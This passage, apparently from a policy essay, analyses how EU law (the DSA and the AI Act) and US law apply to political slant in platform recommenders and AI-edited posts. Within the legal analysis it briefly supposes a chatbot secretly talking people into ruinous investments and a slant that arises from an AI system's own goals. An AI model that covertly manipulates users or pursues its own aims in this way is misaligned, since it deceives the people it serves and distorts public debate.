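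Published ranking code only partly reveals how a platform ranks posts. When Twitter released much of its code in March 2023, the accompanying documents gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75. These weights showed what kinds of engagement the company wanted more of, but outsiders could not tell which posts would benefit because the release left out the trained models that estimate the probability of each kind of engagement. Gauthier and colleagues started their experiment a few months later and found the conservative slant by recording what appeared on people's screens.

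Article 40 of the DSA entitles researchers to public data from the largest platforms, and to internal data if a national regulator approves their project. The European Commission has already had to enforce the public-data requirement. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that neither TikTok nor Meta was giving researchers adequate access (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). That December it fined X €120 million, partly for the same failure. In July 2026 the EU approved X's plan to fix this and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) and Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026).

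Vetted researchers' access to internal data has barely begun. By 19 May 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* points out that researchers get data only to study "systemic risks", a term whose meaning is still in dispute. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a slight slant in edited posts counts as a systemic risk unless someone shows that it harms public debate. But researchers may need the data to show that harm. A sympathetic regulator could approve such a project anyway, since the law covers foreseeable effects as well as proven ones.

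### European rules on risk and manipulation

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year the systemic risks they create, reduce those risks, and pay for an outside audit. The risks include negative effects on public debate, elections and freedom of information. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of services covered by these rules in August 2026. It classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the law has no category for very large AI services (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

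The companies write the risk assessments themselves. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls the published documents legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Scott and Jahangir's outlet built an AI tool to search them.

The European Commission has begun to act on recommender systems, though mostly over harms to health. In July 2026 it preliminarily found that Instagram and Facebook had addictive designs, including highly personalised recommendations. In November, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* objected to "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Neither finding concerns political slant, but the Commission's investigation of X might. In January 2026 the Commission extended that investigation to the platform's move to a recommender system based on Grok.

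These cases take years, so a decision would come long after an election campaign had ended. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and issued its preliminary finding on scam advertisements on 3 December 2026 (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

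The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies whether the distortion is the aim or only the effect, but the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

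A chatbot that secretly talked people into ruinous investments could well meet that test. An assistant that moves each post by 0.03 toward one side almost certainly would not, because it is hard to identify anyone who decided differently or suffered significant harm as a result. The argument about collective thought depends on weak effects like this on nearly everyone, and the ban is designed for strong effects on identifiable people.

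Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the rest of the Act also misses this kind of slant, though they do not discuss the ban. Developers of general-purpose models must document their testing, but it is unclear whether they must test for a slant in edited text. Developers of the largest models must also reduce systemic risks, which the Act defines broadly as large-scale harm to such things as public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a slanted edit is serious enough to count as a systemic risk. Stricter rules cover AI systems intended to influence votes, but a button for improving posts has no such declared purpose.

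The Act applies in stages, so their description of it as not yet in force is too simple. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. The rules for systems intended to influence votes were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that slanted editing is currently legal in the EU, though they accept that evidence of an effect on voting might change this. Their conclusion seems right in practice, but it is less certain under the DSA, where a court could decide that a measurable slant across millions of posts affects public debate.

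### The United States

American law gives platforms much more protection. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote posts, after complaints that the companies were suppressing conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts. But the majority explained that a company expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards, and that the First Amendment protects this as it protects a newspaper's choice of articles. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that few dangers to free expression are greater than a government changing private speech "to achieve its own conception of speech nirvana".

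The decision left open what happens when a feed responds only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts those are. Oddly, this gives an owner who deliberately favours one side the strongest claim to protection, while a slant that no human chose, such as one from an AI system's own goals, may have the weakest.

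The First Amendment can also limit laws that require disclosure. In September 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation, because the law probably compelled the companies to speak. Congress would therefore have trouble requiring risk reports like the DSA's.

Lawsuits over harm may be more promising. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. But in August 2024 another appeals court ruled that it did not protect TikTok's recommendations in a case about a ten-year-old girl's death, because *Moody* implied that those recommendations were TikTok's own speech. However, such suits need an injured person, and a small shift in public opinion does not injure anyone in particular.

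### Who would control the correction

Any authority strong enough to stop an AI from steering opinion could also steer opinion itself. Reason's essay warns that platforms afraid of liability will remove anything that looks risky, and places this in a long history of governments banning books and silencing critics. In its example, a child's asthma might improve with an unapproved use of a drug, but an AI search would leave that use out in favour of approved treatments. Many unapproved treatments do not work, so the example is less one-sided than the essay suggests, but it does show that a rule against misleading people requires somebody to decide what is misleading.

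Governments already influence what AI models say. Radsch, who wants more regulation, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek manipulates its model's answers to fit Communist Party policy, as Chinese law requires. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that were ideologically neutral, and the order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. This gives a company that wants government contracts a reason to adjust the model that everyone else uses.

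The problem remains if owners keep the power. During the 2020 election, Meta decided which news sources were untrustworthy and made them less visible. Many people would approve of that decision, but no voter or court reviewed it. Reason's essay concedes that constitutional protections were designed to restrain governments and do not provide oversight of private AI systems.

Rules can avoid some of this if they don't require officials to judge opinions. A regulator can require Meta to remember a user's choice of feed or to give researchers its data, without saying which posts deserve attention. These rules still have side effects, since the chronological feed in the 2020 experiments showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources. They also depend on users making the choice and on researchers getting the data in time. An order to remove a political slant would not depend on users, but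 someone would have to decide what counts as neutral.
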